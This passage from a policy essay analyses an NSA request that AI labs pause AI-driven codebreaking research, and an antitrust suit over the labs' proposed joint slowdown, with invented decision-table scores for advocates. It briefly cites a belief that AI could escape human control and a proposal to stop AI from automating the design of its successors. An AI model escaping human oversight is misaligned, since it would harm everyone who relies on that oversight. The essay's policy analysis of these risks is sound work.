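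The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and also helps protect American ones, reportedly asked the companies to stop. It wanted them to confine any further research to a small team that coordinates with the agency, as Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, recounted from the newspaper's story. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic's work had been in a holding pattern since October and that Google's came to a virtual standstill in November. The agency was also considering three lasting rules:

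- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant findings.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.

Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. Both companies were rushing to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that relies on different mathematics, and expected to finish in the first half of 2027. The statement did not mention a pause, but it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

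#### Is the request fair?

The NSA's request is in some ways fairer than the Anthropic designation when judged by the five questions. The NSA is allowed to ask companies to stop work, and they are free to agree. It approached at least three companies, so it did not single out a critic. It also asked them to hold back something dangerous, which is what safety advocates usually want governments to do.

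The process is much worse. No public rule sets out when the NSA may ask for a pause, how long one may last or who can challenge it. VandeHei compares the agency's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He still calls the cooperation over encryption "smart, proactive thinking". That may be true, but the NSA belongs to the department that blacklisted Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company in that position felt free to refuse.

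Some secrecy is reasonable, since naming the weak algorithm would show attackers where to look. But officials could publish the legal basis and time limit of a pause without revealing any mathematics.

The government's descriptions of the danger also differed. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but it said in a joint statement with two other agencies that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both descriptions can be true if the danger is serious but some way off, in which case the government has time to write a proper rule.

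#### Theft or independent discovery

Whether a pause makes people safer depends mainly on how an adversary would get the attack. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work. If theft is the likely route, a pause leaves China less to steal. But if Chinese researchers would find the same weaknesses with their own models, a pause mainly stops American defenders from learning which attacks to expect.

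A Reuters source cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. Even Anthropic and OpenAI need until 2027 to replace their own encryption, and most hospitals and banks will probably take longer. If the 90-day estimate is right, a pause cannot delay independent discovery long enough for them to finish. But a country can trail by 90 days in general ability and by much more on a particular piece of mathematics, and the source may have cited the estimate because they want the work to resume.

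Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that labs should be careful about publishing anything that threatens systems in use, particularly while others need time to fix them. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because people trust an encryption system only after it has survived serious attempts to break it, and because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers without such ties commonly make the same point about testing encryption.

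Her argument only partly fits the labs. She credits the strength of modern cryptography largely to open inquiry and independent peer review, and Anthropic and OpenAI are offering neither for these findings. Their research can still warn defenders, but outside cryptographers cannot test it without seeing it.

Attacking old encryption is also less useful than attacking new encryption. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green in July as saying that this could not be a better time for AI to get good at codebreaking, because the world is only now moving to new algorithms. If AI finds a flaw in a new standard this year, everyone may be able to avoid depending on it. Anthropic's papers of 30 November, on a quantum attack against certain schemes of the new type, are the kind of work he had in mind, and Goldwasser judged that the attack needs far too many resources to threaten systems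 in use. But everyone is already supposed to abandon the older encryption. Once defenders know that it is weak, a more efficient attack on it helps attackers much more than it helps them. An advocate could therefore support a pause on attacking the old algorithms and ask the NSA to exempt tests of the new ones.

#### Should the NSA have the first look?

Leicht, in *Locked Down*, observes that nation states have repeatedly taken control of powerful technologies, from tanks and missiles to supercomputers. Most of his examples need factories or rare equipment, but encryption doesn't. In the 1990s, the American government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption programs. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". AI weakens Soghoian's point somewhat, because the best codebreaking models need enormous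 computing power, which a state can restrict, though this gives the state an advantage only while foreign models stay behind.

The NSA probably understands codebreaking better than any other public body, but it has a conflict of interest. If it got the first look at a new weakness, it could tell the companies that need to fix it, or keep quiet and use it to read other people's messages. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without telling Microsoft. Someone then stole the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and the 2017 WannaCry attack used it to disrupt British hospitals and many other organizations.

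A pause keeps a dangerous capability from everyone, at least for a while, whereas a right to the first look gives it to the state. A safety group could therefore support a request to pause but oppose the first look unless Congress required the NSA to warn the owners of affected systems by a fixed date.

#### What the companies are likely to do

Advocates who want to defend open research should not count on the labs to fight for it. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about codebreaking research, which he called a "huge national security issue". The companies' statement hints at frustration, but they gain from cooperating. Anthropic had particular reason to look helpful to the national security agencies because its petition over the designation was still pending.

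Clearance rules might even suit the largest companies, which can afford the paperwork when a small competitor or a university might not. Reuters reported that some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. The rule would harm these researchers most, and they have no part in the negotiations, so they need outside advocates more than OpenAI does.

#### Why advocates may disagree

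A group that worries most about catastrophic misuse could reasonably back the government. Its members would think theft more likely than independent discovery, and they would value proof that officials can get several rival labs to stop a dangerous line of work. A privacy group could reasonably oppose the pause, because its members depend on good encryption and distrust an agency that breaks it. An advocate who thinks each outcome is equally likely to be the better one should set *V* at zero, so a brief for either side isn't worth filing.

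The reuse of arguments matters here too, but this time the government may be the one reusing them. If a safety group argues that officials are allowed to quietly stop any research they consider dangerous, the Pentagon could cite the group to justify suppressing tests that show a military AI system is unreliable. An advocate on the other side could argue that the government needs a court's approval before it stops mathematicians from publishing. That argument would protect people who publish mathematics without giving a company the right to release a dangerous model.

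Both groups could sign the same letter to Congress. They might ask that any pause require a written order, apply to every American developer, expire after 90 days unless a court or congressional committee renews it, and exempt work on the new standards. Neither group would have to praise a company or say whether the first pause was wise.

### Antitrust law and agreements to slow AI

In the cryptography dispute, officials asked companies to stop, and the companies mostly complied. In the dispute over the general pace of AI, the leading companies' chief executives said in September that they wanted to slow down, but the law may forbid them to agree with each other to do so.

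Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, urging the industry to slow down together. He thought it would help if the government mediated the companies' discussions "or at least enabled" them, and asked it to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of all such subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

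The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to the complaint quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic's unilateral training delay in November would therefore be legal even on their theory.

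#### A law that treats everyone alike

The government's conduct is easy to judge here, because refusing to exempt a company from a general law is not a punishment. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, whoever makes them, and people harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. Congress passed it long before Anthropic existed, and a public court will hear the case. President Trump has rejected calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". That is a poor reason to refuse a waiver, but the companies had no right to one.

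Antitrust regulators also have good reason to distrust this sort of agreement. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without a trial. If competitors are allowed to agree on how fast to develop a technology, they might also agree to go slowly on the safety work.

Labs that agreed to limit their speed probably couldn't defend the agreement in court by citing good intentions. A society of professional engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, holding that courts may not excuse an agreement because competition itself is harmful. The Court said that argument belongs in Congress, which can grant an exemption. Labs that said racing makes AI dangerous would make much the same argument as the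 engineers.

The subscribers still have to prove there was an agreement. Four executives who publicly endorse an essay have not necessarily agreed to anything. The subscribers' other evidence includes a July statement in which senior lab employees asked the government to support a global slowdown, and antitrust law generally protects requests of that kind.

#### Whether a waiver is the right remedy

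Felstead (2025) worries in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust suits may deter labs from cooperating in ways such as joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources, even when the public would clearly benefit. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. The companies disagree about how serious the obstacle is. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting safety work.

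*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request itself "a ruse" and proposes another structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

Regulators could help companies share information without granting an exemption, by publishing guidance on what the law already allows. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could usually share data about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The agencies could say something similar about test results and reports of dangerous model behaviour. But officials can promise only that their own agencies will not sue, and that promise would not bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers who brought the September suit.

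The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, offers more protection. It also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors, and companies that follow one get a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this provision in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The government has to approve and supervise such an agreement, so the executives would not be coordinating on their own. The drawback is that the administration would have to want a slowdown.

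#### Who would set the pace

A waiver would give a few executives a decision that affects everyone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objects to the industry regulating itself. He notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was winning the race when it proposed the slowdown, which would keep it ahead if everyone slowed down equally.

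Yandle's theory that firms support the rules that profit them would predict such a proposal from a leading company, but that does not make the proposal wrong. Amodei has since given some evidence of sincerity by delaying Anthropic's own training, though only for six weeks. More important, his later plan relies less on private agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully automating the design of its successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. If Congress set these limits, the companies would not need to agree on them among themselves.

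The subscribers claim that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also says that AI could "kill us all" if private deals between companies govern safety, which safety advocates may find persuasive. But a victory for the subscribers might leave every lab racing, with no law to stop them.

#### Different values, different answers

An advocate can use the same rule to decide whether to support a waiver. The numbers are again invented and use the same scale as before, where the better outcome in a case like Anthropic's was worth 100.

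| | Waiver to share test results and incident reports | Waiver to agree on pace, if the advocate expects the pact to hold | Waiver to agree on pace, if the advocate expects it to be empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| w × V | 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 | 0.01 × 500 = 5.0 | 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 |
| d × I | 0.005 × 40 = 0.2 | 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 | 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 |
| r × P | 0.005 × 30 = 0.15 | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 |
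| Result | Passes, 0.6 to 0.35 | Passes, 5.0 to 2.3 | Fails, 0.5 to 2.3 |

Both advocates could support the waiver for sharing information, because exchanging test results and incident reports does not determine how fast anyone works. Officials should still make sure the meetings don't turn to prices or release dates.

On pace, they disagree only about *V*. Someone who thinks that AI could escape human control within a few years, and that a joint slowdown would give researchers time to prevent it, can accept a real risk of collusion. A sceptic who remembers that Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause because its rivals kept going will doubt that a private pact would last. The rule cannot settle this disagreement, but outside inspections might. If inspectors could check how much computing power each company was using for training, the sceptic would have reason to raise *V*. An advocate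 could make support for any waiver depend on such checks, an end date and open membership, which would stop the leaders from using the pact to shut out smaller rivals.

An advocate can oppose the waiver and still help the companies defend the suit. Campaigners spend much of their time persuading companies to make public commitments, and if a court treated several executives' replies to an essay as a conspiracy, lawyers would tell companies to stop replying. A short brief could ask the judge to dismiss the claim to the extent that it relies on public appeals for regulation.

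The brief should not claim that public statements can never form an agreement. In 2015 airline passengers sued over an alleged pact to limit flights, and part of their evidence was that executives had publicly praised "discipline" in adding seats. If a court adopted such a broad rule to protect Amodei's essay, similar cases would be harder to bring, including any against AI companies that use public statements to agree to do less safety testing.
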